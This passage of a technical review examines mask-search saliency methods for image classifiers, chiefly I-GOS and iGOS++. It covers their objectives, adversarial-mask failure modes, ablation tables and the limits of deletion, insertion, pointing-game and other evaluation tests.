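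I-GOS also tends to fail when the network's confidence is below 0.01 or its prediction is wrong. In one failed example from Qi and colleagues, the class probability did not rise until almost all the pixels were restored. The developers' page in the explainable-AI toolkit XAITK, *Integrated-Gradient Optimized Saliency Maps (iGOS++/I-GOS)*, attributes such failures to integrating gradients along the path between the image and the baseline. The score hardly changes along that path when the initial confidence is so low. If f_c is the probability, the sum Σ M_i·D_i at the unmasked image cannot exceed 0.01, and the penalties easily outweigh it.

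But ordinary gradients would not solve this, because hiding the evidence can lower the probability by at most 0.01 whichever direction the search takes. Qi and colleagues describe the failure as common to optimisation-based methods. When they tested how well the heatmaps located objects, very small output scores badly affected both I-GOS and the 2017 method. Low confidence doesn't explain why a confident but wrong prediction would also cause trouble. The failed example that Khorram and colleagues show for iGOS++ was both wrong and low in confidence, so we can't tell from it whether the error or the low confidence caused the failure.

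## Masks that fool the classifier, and the iGOS++ remedy

Adversarial masks can have low objective values, and a better optimiser is better at finding them. It can therefore lower the objective and still produce a worse heatmap.

### A mask search is a restricted attack

An adversarial attack looks for a small change Δ to the image that destroys the classifier's prediction, for example by minimising

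f_c(I + Δ) + ‖Δ‖²

Li compares this objective with the one for masks. (His paper prints a minus sign before ‖Δ‖², which would reward large changes.) The resemblance is close, because a masked image is the original plus a change:

Φ(I, M) = I − (1 − M)⊙(I − Ĩ)

A mask search is therefore an attack with Δ = −(1 − M)⊙(I − Ĩ). It has less freedom than an ordinary attack because each pixel can only move towards its baseline value, and all three colour channels move by the same fraction. But a 224×224 mask still has 50,176 fractions to adjust, one for each pixel.

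To estimate the effect of that freedom, suppose the raw class score is linear and hiding any one pixel raises or lowers it by 0.01 with equal chance. Hiding the whole image typically changes the score by only about 2, because the changes mostly cancel. About half the pixels lower the score when hidden. A mask that hides 5% of each of these and leaves the others alone lowers the score by 25,088 × 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 12.5, although a viewer would hardly notice the difference. With a 28×28 mask, each cell covers 64 pixels whose effects mostly cancel, so the best mask that hides 5% of each chosen cell lowers the score by only about 1.2.

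The penalties may not prevent this. With the weights that Fong and Vedaldi published for 28×28 masks (λ1 = 10⁻⁴, λ2 = 10⁻² and β = 3), the faint 224×224 pattern has a size penalty of about 0.125 and a total variation penalty of about 0.06. A fall of 12.5 in the raw score can take the class probability from almost 1 to almost 0, a much larger change than the two penalties combined. The total variation penalty is especially small for faint patterns because it cubes the differences between neighbouring mask values, and 0.05³ is only 0.000125.

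Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, show a mask that changed a photograph of a tabby cat almost imperceptibly but stopped a network from recognising the cat, which it had previously done with confidence. Fong and Vedaldi give two more examples. In one, the mask drew structured swirls along the rim of a cup when the penalties were ten times weaker than their standard ones. In the other, the mask left a pole untouched and drew sharp artefacts in the sky behind it, even with the standard penalty weights.

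Such masks reveal something about the network, but Fong and Vedaldi exclude them because the resulting images would almost never occur in normal use.

### Blur, smoothness, noise and coarse masks

The sky example used a constant colour as the filling, which lets a mask create edges anywhere. A blurred baseline limits this. In a clear sky, the photograph and its blurred copy are nearly identical, so I − Ĩ is close to zero and the mask can change almost nothing. In textured regions, the mask can still produce fine patterns, but only by weakening existing detail.

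However, blur leaves much of the evidence in place when that evidence consists of broad shapes. Dabkowski and Gal give seashores and mountains as examples. They trained a separate network to produce masks. To stop it from adapting to one kind of filling, they used a blurred copy of the image half the time and a random colour with added noise the other half.

Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, compared baselines for a version of iGOS++ that explains answers to questions about images. On one set of questions, the insertion score was 0.811 with a blurred baseline, 0.696 with noise and 0.644 with a blank image. Blur also had the highest insertion score on the other two sets, while the deletion scores differed much less. The insertion test starts from a baseline image, so part of the gap in insertion scores may come from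 the test rather than from better masks.

Total variation penalises irregular patterns, but its effect depends on the weight and on the power β, as the calculation above shows. Qi and colleagues use a much larger nominal weight than Fong and Vedaldi did, although the two weights are comparable only if both implementations add up the differences in the same way.

I-GOS adds noise to the photograph, so a pattern that works only for one exact set of pixel values contributes less to the averaged gradient. The noise can't help in the linear example, because a linear score has the same gradient for every image. It therefore protects against patterns that rely on the network's non-linearity, while smoothness and coarse masks also limit the accumulation of many tiny effects.

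A coarse mask is the strictest of these safeguards. Bilinear interpolation computes each value of the enlarged mask as a weighted average of the nearest cells, so the mask can't contain a pattern finer than its grid. It also can't follow thin objects, because one cell of a 28×28 mask spans 8 pixels, which may be wider than an insect's leg. Qi and colleagues generally find 28×28 heatmaps more appealing, but sometimes need 224×224 to capture thin parts.

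Another option is to change the classifier instead of the mask. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) studies methods that keep training the classifier, so that optimising a mask can't exploit the weaknesses of one fixed network. The resulting heatmap shows everything that some classifier could use to recognise the object. This may help locate objects, but it no longer explains the original network's decision.

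### Removing the safeguards from I-GOS

Qi and colleagues' ablation study on VGG19 gave these results:

| Version | Deletion, 224×224 | Deletion, 28×28 | Insertion, 224×224 | Insertion, 28×28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full I-GOS | 0.0336 | 0.0899 | 0.5246 | 0.5701 |
| No total variation | 0.0308 | 0.0841 | 0.3712 | 0.5181 |
| No noise | 0.0559 | 0.0872 | 0.4194 | 0.5634 |
| Fixed step size | 0.0393 | 0.0906 | 0.5024 | 0.5403 |

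Without total variation, the deletion score improves slightly at both resolutions, but the insertion score at 224×224 falls by 29%. You would expect this from adversarial masks, which destroy the prediction efficiently but mark pixels that contain little the network can recognise on its own.

Removing the noise has a different effect at 224×224, where the deletion score gets worse as well. The noise may help the search itself, perhaps by smoothing out small dips in the objective. Alternatively, masks found without noise may depend on exact intermediate values, such as hiding 5% of a pixel. The deletion test would break such a pattern, because it uses only the ranking of the pixels and removes each one completely. Both explanations fit the scores.

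At 28×28, noise hardly matters and removing total variation lowers the insertion score much less than at 224×224, because coarse masks already prevent most of the harm. At 224×224, the safeguards matter far more than the line search.

Qi and colleagues also show a daddy longlegs at 224×224. With noise, the heatmap covers each whole leg. Without noise, it is more scattered, and they suggest that breaking each leg may have been enough to reduce the network's confidence. If so, the mask hid real evidence, but only part of what the network needs.

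### Evidence that works only in combination

Suppose the classifier needs two regions together, so that the score is ab, where a and b are their mask values. As before, each fully hidden region costs λ = 0.1. The deletion game minimises

ab + 0.1·[(1 − a) + (1 − b)]

The objective is 1.0 when everything is visible. Hiding one region reduces the score to zero and the objective to 0.1. Hiding both regions gives an objective of 0.2, because the second adds a penalty without lowering the score further. The best mask therefore marks only one region, and a perfect optimiser would return it.

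If you reveal that region alone, the score is again zero, because the other region is missing. The heatmap has found something necessary but not sufficient. To correct this, subtract the score of the image in which only the marked part is visible, Φ(I, 1 − M):

ab − (1 − a)(1 − b) + 0.1·[(1 − a) + (1 − b)]

The value for one marked region stays at 0.1, while the value for two falls to 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, so the best mask now marks both.

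Khorram and colleagues illustrate the problem with a photograph of a tiger beetle. A mask can stop the network from recognising the beetle by covering just a few points that break up its thin legs. I-GOS produced a scattered high-resolution mask of this kind, and the network had very little confidence in "tiger beetle" when it received only the marked pixels. With the same number of pixels from the iGOS++ heatmap, 6% of the image, its confidence was 99.2%. This is one example that they chose, but it matches the fall in insertion scores they observe as masks become finer.

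The opposite problem arises if a search looks only for sufficient evidence. Dabkowski and Gal applied Fong and Vedaldi's optimisation to a picture of several seals. The smallest sufficient region contained little more than part of one seal's face with its whiskers, yet the network was over 90% confident. The smallest region whose removal destroyed the prediction was much larger. They wanted a heatmap that passes both tests, and in 2017 they proposed an objective that, apart from the size and smoothness penalties, minimises

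−log f_c(Φ(I, 1 − M)) + 5·f_c(Φ(I, M))^0.3

The logarithm is steep when the revealed part gives a very low probability, which pushes the search strongly towards revealing more. The power of 0.3 has a similar effect on the other term, where even a remaining probability of 0.01 adds 5 × 0.01^0.3 ≈ 1.26 to the objective. Dabkowski and Gal combined deletion and preservation before iGOS++ did, but they used their objective to train a network that produces masks rather than to optimise a mask for each image.

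### What the insertion term does to local optima

The second term also changes the search. In the example above,

ab − (1 − a)(1 − b) = a + b − 1

which is linear, so gradient descent has no local optimum to get stuck in. The same happens in the earlier example with two copies of an object, where either copy was enough. The score was a + b − ab, the revealed part has a score of 1 − ab, and the difference is again a + b − 1. Ordinary gradient descent on the combined objective would leave the unmasked image immediately and hide both copies, without any integrated gradients.

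This works for every quadratic score, because the second-order terms in f_c(Φ(I, M)) and f_c(Φ(I, 1 − M)) cancel. It stops working when more than two regions interact. For example, if a leg has three sections and the network needs all of them, the score is the product abc. With λ = 0.1, the combined objective is 1.0 with no section marked, 0.1 with one, 0.2 with two and −0.7 with all three. The mask that marks one section is a local optimum, because hiding a little of a second section adds to the penalty and reveals nothing recognisable.

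When gradient descent starts from the unmasked image, all three sections have the same slope, so it fades them together and finds the best mask. If one section fades well before the others, the search can stop there. A long, thin object is like a chain of many such sections, so its mask is difficult to optimise even with the right objective.

### Two masks and their product

Khorram and colleagues first tried the obvious extension of I-GOS, which adds the insertion term for the same mask. They found that separate masks worked better. In iGOS++, a deletion mask M_x and an insertion mask M_y each have their own score term, and their product M_xy = M_x⊙M_y has two. The search minimises

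f_c(Φ(I, M_x)) − f_c(Φ(I, 1 − M_y)) + f_c(Φ(I, M_xy)) − f_c(Φ(I, 1 − M_xy)) + g(M_xy)

The first term is low if hiding the region M_x marks destroys the prediction. The second is low if the region M_y marks is enough for the prediction when the baseline replaces the rest of the image. The third and fourth apply the same two criteria to the product, M_xy, and g contains its size and smoothness penalties. The heatmap is 1 − M_xy.

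Multiplying the masks roughly combines the regions they mark. If either mask is 0 in a cell, the product is 0 and the heatmap marks that cell fully. If both are 0.5, the product is 0.25 and the heatmap shows 0.75. In the example where both regions are needed, M_x can hide one region while M_y marks both. The product then marks both, and the objective is 0 − 1 + 0 − 1 + 0.2 = −1.8. Marking the same single region in both masks gives a worse value, 0.1.

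Khorram and colleagues apply the penalties only to the product and report that this is sufficient. I-GOS's averaged gradients replace the ordinary ones in all four score terms. For deletion, the average runs over images between the masked image and the baseline. For insertion, it runs from the image that shows only the marked part towards the full photograph, where the class score is high. The search adds noise only when computing the gradients of the first two terms, which involve M_x and M_y separately.

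Khorram and colleagues also scored the two masks individually on ResNet50:

| Mask | Deletion, 224×224 | Deletion, 28×28 | Insertion, 224×224 | Insertion, 28×28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M_x (deletion) | 0.0268 | 0.1011 | 0.5008 | 0.5536 |
| M_y (insertion) | 0.0594 | 0.1788 | 0.7184 | 0.6912 |
| M_xy (product) | 0.0328 | 0.0929 | 0.7261 | 0.7332 |

The last value is 0.7284 in the paper's other tables. At 224×224, the product scores slightly worse than the deletion mask on the deletion test but much better on the insertion test. At 28×28, it scores better than either mask on both tests. M_x tends to be scattered and M_y smoother and more compact, so each mask seems to supply something the other misses.

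### Smoothness that follows the image

Ordinary total variation penalises a change in the mask equally whether it falls at the edge of an object or in the middle of it. Khorram and colleagues replace it with bilateral total variation:

BTV(M) = Σ_u exp(−∇I(u)²/σ²) · ‖∇M(u)‖_β^β

where ∇I(u) is the difference in pixel values between neighbours. If neighbouring pixels have the same colour, the exponential is 1 and the full penalty applies. If their colours differ strongly, it is close to 0 and the mask can change there almost for free. A mask that covers only one point on a uniformly coloured leg pays for the two breaks along the leg, while a mask that covers the whole leg can end at its outline at little cost.

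With the published settings of β = 2 and σ = 0.01, a colour difference of 0.01 reduces the weight to 0.37, and a difference of 0.02 reduces it to 0.018. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a difference of 0.02 is about 5 of the usual 256 levels, which is barely visible. The penalty would then have almost no effect in textured areas such as fur or grass and act mainly on plain surfaces.

In Khorram and colleagues' pictures of the tiger beetle, the heatmap made with bilateral total variation stays on the insect, while ordinary total variation leaves scattered marks at several values of λ2. More scatter might be expected from the bilateral version, because its weight is never above 1 and so its penalty is never larger than the ordinary one for the same mask and λ2. Letting the mask stop at the insect's outline without penalty may matter more than the total amount of smoothing. But the comparison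 covers a single image, and their ablation table has no row with ordinary total variation.

### The iGOS++ ablation

The other change is the revised line search, which sums the objective over the 20 scaled masks. A step passes the test if

Σ_s F((s/S)·(M − α·TG)) − Σ_s F((s/S)·M) ≤ −α·β·‖TG‖²

The symbols mean the same as in the I-GOS line search, so β here is not the power in the smoothness penalty. The table below shows the results on ResNet50.

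| Version | Deletion, 224×224 | Deletion, 28×28 | Insertion, 224×224 | Insertion, 28×28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-GOS | 0.0420 | 0.1059 | 0.5846 | 0.5986 |
| Insertion term only | 0.0760 | 0.1321 | 0.6192 | 0.7231 |
| I-GOS plus insertion term, one mask | 0.0322 | 0.2037 | 0.6175 | 0.5103 |
| iGOS++, no noise | 0.0490 | 0.0904 | 0.5943 | 0.7108 |
| iGOS++, fixed step size | 0.0332 | 0.1052 | 0.5695 | 0.7060 |
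| iGOS++, no bilateral total variation | 0.0245 | 0.0813 | 0.6742 | 0.6825 |
| Full iGOS++ | 0.0328 | 0.0929 | 0.7261 | 0.7284 |

At 28×28, optimising the insertion term alone with a single mask gives an insertion score of 0.7231, almost as high as the full method's 0.7284. So the gain in insertion at this resolution comes from adding insertion to the objective. The rest of iGOS++ mainly improves the deletion score, from 0.1321 to 0.0929.

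Simply adding the insertion term to I-GOS fails badly at 28×28, where both scores are worse than with either term alone. Khorram and colleagues attribute this to saddle points that arise when two competing terms act on the same mask. At 224×224, however, the simple version beats I-GOS on both scores and nearly equals the insertion-only version on insertion, with less than half its deletion score, which contradicts their statement that it performs worse than either alternative.

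They also compared the final values of f_c(Φ(I, M)) − f_c(Φ(I, 1 − M)) on 500 images at 28×28. This difference lies between −1 and 1 if f_c is a probability, and lower is better. At their usual penalty weights, λ1 = 1 and λ2 = 20, the simple version reached −0.374 and iGOS++ −0.649. With λ2 = 2, the values were −0.869 and −0.971, so weaker smoothing reduced the gap from 0.275 to 0.102. iGOS++ had the lower value in all four settings tested.

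These numbers don't fully show that separate masks are better at avoiding local optima. Under the formula given, the comparison leaves out the size penalty, so a method could reach a lower value by marking more of the image. iGOS++ also has four score terms where the simple version has two, so with the same λ1 and λ2, the penalties carry about twice the relative weight in the simple version. Part of its failure could be due to tuning.

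Xing and colleagues also found that a single mask can work for both terms, though they used different models and a different task. Their single mask did only slightly worse than separate masks. On one set of questions, the deletion and insertion scores were 0.292 and 0.953 with one mask, and 0.279 and 0.965 with two. The single mask took 7.4 seconds per sample, compared with 19.1 seconds for separate masks. To stabilise the search, they added a convex penalty that gradually fades out.

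In the remaining rows, at 224×224, a fixed step size lowers the insertion score by 0.157 to 0.5695, below that of I-GOS. The same change to I-GOS on VGG19 lowers the score by only 0.022. Either the step size matters more with a larger set of competing terms, or ResNet50 is more sensitive to it. Removing the noise at this resolution lowers the insertion score by 0.132, again much more than at 28×28.

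Removing bilateral total variation gives the best deletion scores in the table at both resolutions but lowers the insertion scores. Without this smoothness term, the search finds more adversarial masks, even with the insertion term in the objective. Differences of this size are unlikely to be chance, because Khorram and colleagues measured a standard deviation of only about 0.001 for the full method's insertion score at 224×224.

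### An insertion score can be misleading too

Qi and colleagues treat a good insertion score as a sign that a mask is not adversarial. This is a fair test for I-GOS, which never optimises insertion, but it is weaker for iGOS++ because insertion is part of what iGOS++ optimises. Khorram and colleagues argue that an adversarial mask is unlikely to satisfy both deletion and insertion.

They support this by using a standard attack to make VGG19 classify four photographs as a Persian cat, then using iGOS++ to explain that prediction. The class probability reached its original value only after almost every pixel was restored. They conclude that the insertion score shows whether a mask is adversarial. However, the attack altered the images, not the masks. It probably spread its effect over many pixels, so even a correct heatmap would need most of the image restored to reproduce the prediction.

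Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, show that a mask can add evidence for a class as well as remove it. They optimised masks for classes that were not in the picture. For a photograph of a bird, the network gave "frog" a probability of at most 0.00001, but a mask optimised for "frog" had an insertion score of 0.71, compared with 0.90 for a mask optimised for the correct class. For a ship, a "cat" mask reached 0.18. These searches included a total variation penalty. The shape and position of the hidden area can resemble features of the wrong class, even though every visible pixel comes from the original photograph.

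The deletion terms in iGOS++ would offer little protection in such a case. The probability of "frog" is almost zero before the search hides anything, so these terms are already as low as they can get. They do constrain the mask for the class that the network predicts, so Khorram and colleagues' argument is stronger there.

Gupta and colleagues propose testing a method on several classes for each image. A method is complete if the insertion score is high whenever the network gives the class a high probability, and sound if the score is low whenever the probability is low. Their soundness score divides the network's probability by the insertion score and caps the result at 1, with a floor for very small probabilities. Penalising total variation and enlarging a coarse mask both improve soundness, which justifies these safeguards without relying on how natural the masks look to people.

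Their insertion test fills the hidden pixels with grey, which creates sharper borders than blur, so the frog result may exaggerate the risk for iGOS++. A user can check for this risk by generating a heatmap for a class the network has firmly rejected. If the marked pixels alone produce a confident prediction of that class, the same settings could also create evidence for the class the network did predict.

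## Comparison across resolutions and with other methods

Published comparisons of mask search with other attribution methods rely mainly on deletion and insertion scores. Qi and colleagues computed both for 5,000 randomly chosen images from ImageNet's validation set, on VGG19 and ResNet50, and Khorram and colleagues later did the same for iGOS++. Both scores used a heavily blurred copy of the image as the baseline for every method.

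### Scores on ResNet50

Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better.

| Method | Deletion, 224×224 | Insertion, 224×224 | Deletion, 28×28 | Insertion, 28×28 | Deletion, 7×7 | Insertion, 7×7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | – | – | – | – | 0.1675 | 0.6521 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.0907 | 0.2921 | – | – | – | – |
| RISE | 0.1196 | 0.5637 | – | – | – | – |
| 2017 mask method | 0.0468 | 0.4962 | 0.1151 | 0.5559 | 0.2259 | 0.6003 |
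| I-GOS | 0.0420 | 0.5846 | 0.1059 | 0.5986 | 0.1607 | 0.6632 |
| iGOS++ | 0.0328 | 0.7261 | 0.0929 | 0.7284 | 0.1810 | 0.7332 |

iGOS++ has the best score in five of the six columns. Its insertion score is higher than that of I-GOS by 24% at 224×224, 22% at 28×28 and 11% at 7×7. The exception is deletion at 7×7, where both I-GOS and Grad-CAM do better. On VGG19, iGOS++ also trails I-GOS slightly in deletion at 224×224, with 0.0344 against 0.0336. Khorram and colleagues write that iGOS++ is superior at all resolutions, which is true of insertion but not of every deletion score.

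At 7×7, I-GOS beats Grad-CAM by only 0.007 in deletion and 0.011 in insertion. Qi and colleagues explain that a map with 49 cells leaves little room to improve either score. iGOS++ later reached 0.7332 in insertion with the same 49 cells, which contradicts their explanation for that score. On VGG19, where Grad-CAM's map has 14×14 cells, I-GOS has a clearer lead, with 0.1213 against 0.1527 in deletion and 0.6387 against 0.5938 in insertion.

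These results are for older networks, VGG19 from 2014 and ResNet50 from 2015, and the methods may rank differently on newer classifiers such as vision transformers.

Scores from two networks are also hard to compare. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, point out that the curves depend on how each network calibrates its probabilities. The good deletion curve in the earlier example fell from 0.9 to 0 and scored 0.225. A network whose probabilities were always two thirds as high would score 0.15, although its curve would have the same shape. Jeanneret and colleagues therefore rescale each average curve by its highest and lowest values before computing the area, which gives 0.25 for both networks here.

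### Why finer masks lower both scores

As the mask resolution increases from 7×7 to 224×224, the deletion score of I-GOS on ResNet50 improves from 0.1607 to 0.0420, while its insertion score worsens from 0.6632 to 0.5846. Khorram and colleagues report that both scores tend to fall as resolution increases for all the methods.

The deletion score falls because a fine map makes it possible to destroy a feature by removing very few pixels. Suppose a network recognises an insect by a leg that is 4 pixels wide. With a 224×224 map, removing a 4×4 patch, or 0.03% of the image, is enough to cut the leg. The smallest cut with a 7×7 map removes a whole cell of 32×32 pixels, or 2% of the image. A curve that stayed at 1 until about 8 of the 49 cells were gone and then dropped to 0 would give a deletion score of 0.1607. A score of 0.0420 corresponds to removing the area of about 2 cells.

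Insertion also gets harder at higher resolutions, because a convolutional network extracts features more easily from a connected region than from isolated pixels. The first step with a 7×7 map restores 1,024 neighbouring pixels, which may contain an eye or a wheel, while a 224×224 map can scatter the same number of pixels across the picture.

Part of the change in scores across resolutions comes from the test and part from the mask search. Excitation BP, which passes a signal back from the class to the image by a probabilistic winner-take-all rule, involves no mask search, yet its scores change in the same direction. On VGG19, from 14×14 to 224×224, its deletion score falls by 12% and its insertion score by 13%, while those of I-GOS fall by 72% and 18%. The much larger fall in deletion for I-GOS suggests that a fine mask allows the search to find small, highly damaging changes.

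Scores are therefore comparable only at equal resolution. At 7×7, I-GOS has a slightly better insertion score than Grad-CAM, even though Grad-CAM's 0.6521 at that resolution is much better than the 0.5846 of I-GOS at 224×224. Averaging every fine map down to 7×7 would put all the methods on the same grid, but it would lose the detail that makes a fine map worth computing.

Maps with the same nominal resolution can still differ in structure. RISE builds its 224×224 maps from soft blocks, so the highest-ranked pixels tend to form connected regions, which should improve its insertion score and worsen its deletion score. At 224×224, I-GOS leads RISE in insertion by only 0.021 on ResNet50 and 0.011 on VGG19, but its deletion score is about a third of RISE's on both networks.

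The insertion score of iGOS++ on ResNet50 falls by 1% when the mask resolution rises from 7×7 to 224×224, compared with 12% for I-GOS. Khorram and colleagues conclude that a high resolution is a safer choice with iGOS++ than with I-GOS. However, they also changed the weight of the size penalty, which is 10 at 224×224 and 1 at all other resolutions. In their pictures, coarse masks locate objects less well than fine masks when a photograph contains several, such as a group of Granny Smith apples. An average score doesn't capture this difference.

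### Methods that optimise their own test

I-GOS optimises almost exactly what the deletion test measures, with the same kind of blur, so a good deletion score mainly confirms that the search worked. Only insertion is an independent check. On ResNet50 at 224×224, I-GOS scores 0.088 higher on insertion than the 2017 mask method. Neither method has an unfair advantage here, because both optimise deletion.

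The iGOS++ objective includes both deletion and insertion, so neither score is an independent test of the method. Its large lead in insertion shows that the optimisation works, but it can't show that the maps are better in other ways.

The baseline also favours the mask methods. RISE sets hidden pixels to zero, and Qi and colleagues illustrate integrated gradients with a grey baseline, so the resulting maps describe the effect of greying pixels out. The test measures the effect of blurring them.

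One remedy is to score the maps with a filling that the search never used, as Fong and Vedaldi did when they tested their blur-trained masks with constant colours and noise. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), which proposes optimising the areas under both curves directly, evaluates methods with two kinds of perturbation because the curves can be sensitive to the choice of perturbation. It also measures the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class.

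Its main score is the insertion area minus the deletion area. For the ResNet50 table at 7×7, this works out to 0.485 for Grad-CAM, 0.503 for I-GOS and 0.552 for iGOS++, so iGOS++ comes first despite its weaker deletion score. But the combined score is also the closest to the objective that iGOS++ optimises.

Khorram and colleagues concede that the two scores are not perfect, but prefer them because the tests intervene on the image, which they consider necessary for understanding causality. This is a good reply to the charge that the comparison is circular, because hiding the marked pixels either lowers the probability or doesn't, regardless of how the map was found. In one of Qi and colleagues' examples, which used an optimised mask, the network could hardly recognise a trailer truck without its wheels, and it could recognise the truck from the wheels alone.

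Applying a mask shows how the network responds to an edited image, which is less than most users want to know. If the edit itself confuses the network, as an adversarial mask does, we can learn little from the response about how the network classified the original photograph.

### The pointing game

In the pointing game, a heatmap scores a hit if its highest-ranked pixel lies inside the box that a person drew around the object. The accuracy is the share of hits, averaged over the object categories. Qi and colleagues ran it with VGG16 on 2,000 images from each of MSCOCO and PASCAL VOC 2007, two collections of photographs with annotated objects.

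| Method | MSCOCO (%) | VOC 2007 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Excitation BP | 49.60 | 80.00 |
| RISE | 50.71 | 87.33 |
| 2017 mask method, 14×14 | 40.03 | 79.45 |
| 2017 mask method, 28×28 | 43.24 | 77.57 |
| I-GOS, 14×14 | 47.16 | 85.81 |
| I-GOS, 28×28 | 49.62 | 83.61 |

RISE performs best on both collections. On MSCOCO, I-GOS leads Excitation BP by 0.02 percentage points at 28×28 and trails it at 14×14, although Qi and colleagues write that I-GOS beats all the other methods. They ran only the mask methods themselves and took the figures for RISE and Excitation BP from the RISE paper, so small differences in this table mean little.

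I-GOS more clearly beats the 2017 method, by 6 to 7 points in all four comparisons. Neither method optimises agreement with annotated boxes, so this result supports I-GOS independently of the deletion and insertion scores.

Qi and colleagues nevertheless consider the game a poor test of an explanation, and Khorram and colleagues dropped it altogether. They give several reasons:

- Networks sometimes use the background to recognise an object.
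- The game demands the right location even when the network misclassifies the image.
- Some methods that pass gradients back to the image partly reconstruct the photograph. They can score well because their maps outline objects clearly, whatever the network relies on.
- The results agree poorly with those of other tests. Excitation BP almost matches RISE on MSCOCO, but on VGG19 at 224×224 its deletion score is 0.2037, compared with 0.1082 for RISE.

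The objection about background is the strongest, and Petsiuk and colleagues raised it against human outlines too. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) also notes that a faithful map can reveal a shortcut that people don't want the network to use. Poor agreement with other tests is a weaker argument, because it doesn't show which test is wrong.

The pointing game also uses only the map's highest-valued pixel, so a map could mark half the picture and still score a hit if that pixel lay on the object. Qi and colleagues suggest that this suits RISE, whose maps may be good at pointing but too diffuse to score well on deletion.

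### What replaces the removed pixels

*Back to the Baseline* found that the baseline can change the ranking of methods, and an example with two pixels is enough to show how. Suppose the score is x₁ − x₂, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and the image has x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.2. One heatmap ranks pixel 1 first, and another ranks pixel 2 first.

With a black baseline, removing pixel 1 lowers the score from 0.6 to −0.2, while removing pixel 2 raises it to 0.8. The deletion areas are 0.05 for the map that starts with pixel 1 and 0.55 for the other, so the first map is far better. With a white baseline, removing pixel 1 raises the score to 0.8 and removing pixel 2 lowers it to −0.2. The two areas swap, so the second map is far better. Each result is correct for its own baseline.

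It is less clear how often this happens with real heatmaps. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) developed four new scores based on removing pixels and applied them to ten heatmap methods on four network architectures. They normally set removed pixels to black, but report the same trends with blur, noise and several other fillings. However, their scores are not the standard deletion and insertion scores, and two similar methods can still swap ranks when the overall trend is stable. The large insertion gap between integrated gradients and I-GOS is therefore more likely to remain under a different baseline than the small gap between I-GOS and Grad-CAM at 7×7.

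*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, lists further choices that affect such tests. One is the size of the pieces removed, whose effect also appears in the scores at different resolutions. Another is whether to record the probability of the predicted class or of the correct one. For the black sheep that a network detected as a cow, the heatmap was meant to explain the "cow" prediction, so recording the probability of "sheep" while deleting the evidence for "cow" would measure something else.

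### Images unlike the training data

A photograph with its most important parts blurred or blacked out looks unlike anything in the training set. If the class probability falls, the cause may be the missing evidence or the strangeness of the image. Blurring doesn't solve this, because a photograph that is blurred in some places and sharp in others is still unusual.

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) to separate these explanations. The test removes the highest-ranked pixels from the training and test images, trains a new network on the edited images and measures how much accuracy falls. Because the new network is trained on edited images, the edited test images are no longer unlike its training data. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, several attribution methods scored close to a random ranking of the pixels.

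Retraining creates a different problem, because the new network may not use the same evidence as the old one. Suppose each training photograph contains two dogs, and the original network uses only the larger one. A correct heatmap marks the larger dog. When that dog is removed from the photographs, the new network can learn to recognise the smaller one and may lose hardly any accuracy, so the correct heatmap scores poorly.

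ROAR would also take a long time with mask search. Producing a heatmap for each of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images on one graphics card would take about 22 days with I-GOS, at 1.5 seconds per image, and about six months with iGOS++, at 12 seconds. Neither Qi and colleagues nor Khorram and colleagues report ROAR results.

Later work found that filling the removed pixels with a fixed value can itself distort the results. This led to ROAD (remove and debias), which fills the gaps in a way that stays closer to the training data. ROAD needs no retraining, so it tests the network that the user wants to explain. However, a realistic filling may restore some of the removed evidence. For example, if a test removes the middle of an insect's leg and fills the gap from the surrounding pixels, part of the leg may reappear.

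Daroya and colleagues avoid removing pixels at all. In their view, it is hard to justify any expectation about how an explanation should behave on images outside the training distribution. They change the whole image by flips, small rotations or changes in contrast, which the networks also met during training, and measure two properties:

- Consistency is the average similarity between the maps before and after a change that leaves the prediction the same. For a flip, they first flip the second map back.
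- Sensitivity is the average difference between the maps when the prediction does change, either because of the edit or because the network is at an earlier stage of its training.

The COSE score is the harmonic mean, 2 × consistency × sensitivity / (consistency + sensitivity). A map that never changes has a consistency of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, so its COSE score is 0. Grad-CAM did best among seven methods, although its maps varied too little on datasets with very similar classes. All seven methods had higher average scores on transformers than on convolutional networks.

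The study included no mask-search method, so it doesn't rank I-GOS or iGOS++. COSE also can't establish that the marked pixels matter. Reversing the ranking in every heatmap would probably produce similar scores, because the reversed maps would change whenever the originals did, even though they would mark the least important pixels.

### Fake-CAM and the randomisation checks

A useless heatmap can get an excellent score on some tests. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) showed this with Fake-CAM, a map that gives full importance to every pixel except one in the corner, regardless of the network or the content of the image.

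Fake-CAM gets misleadingly good scores on tests that multiply the image by the heatmap and run the network on the result. If the original class score is y and the new one is o, the drop is max(0, y − o)/y, expressed as a percentage, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 is a drop of 25%. Average Drop is the mean drop over all images, and Average Increase is the share of images for which the score goes up. In one set of results, Grad-CAM had an Average Drop of 66.42% and an Average Increase of 5.92%. Fake-CAM had 0.15% and 45.51%, because multiplying by its heatmap leaves the image almost unchanged.

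Fake-CAM's trick works because these measures don't penalise a map for marking everything. Deletion and insertion are less vulnerable because they use only the order of the pixels. Fake-CAM ranks almost all pixels equally, so the order of removal would be arbitrary and it would score poorly. In a mask search, the size penalty prevents the same trick.

Adebayo and colleagues introduced another kind of test that checks whether a heatmap depends on the network at all. One version replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, and another retrains the network on random labels. If the heatmap stays the same, it can't explain what the network learned. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* reports that some saliency methods are insensitive to the network's parameters or to the labels.

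Khorram and colleagues consider both versions for iGOS++. For random weights, they argue that the class probability falls to almost zero even if only one layer is random. The search then has nothing to remove and returns its starting mask, which hides nothing and looks quite different from a normal result. That difference is enough to pass the check, but any method that returned a blank map whenever the probability was low would also pass.

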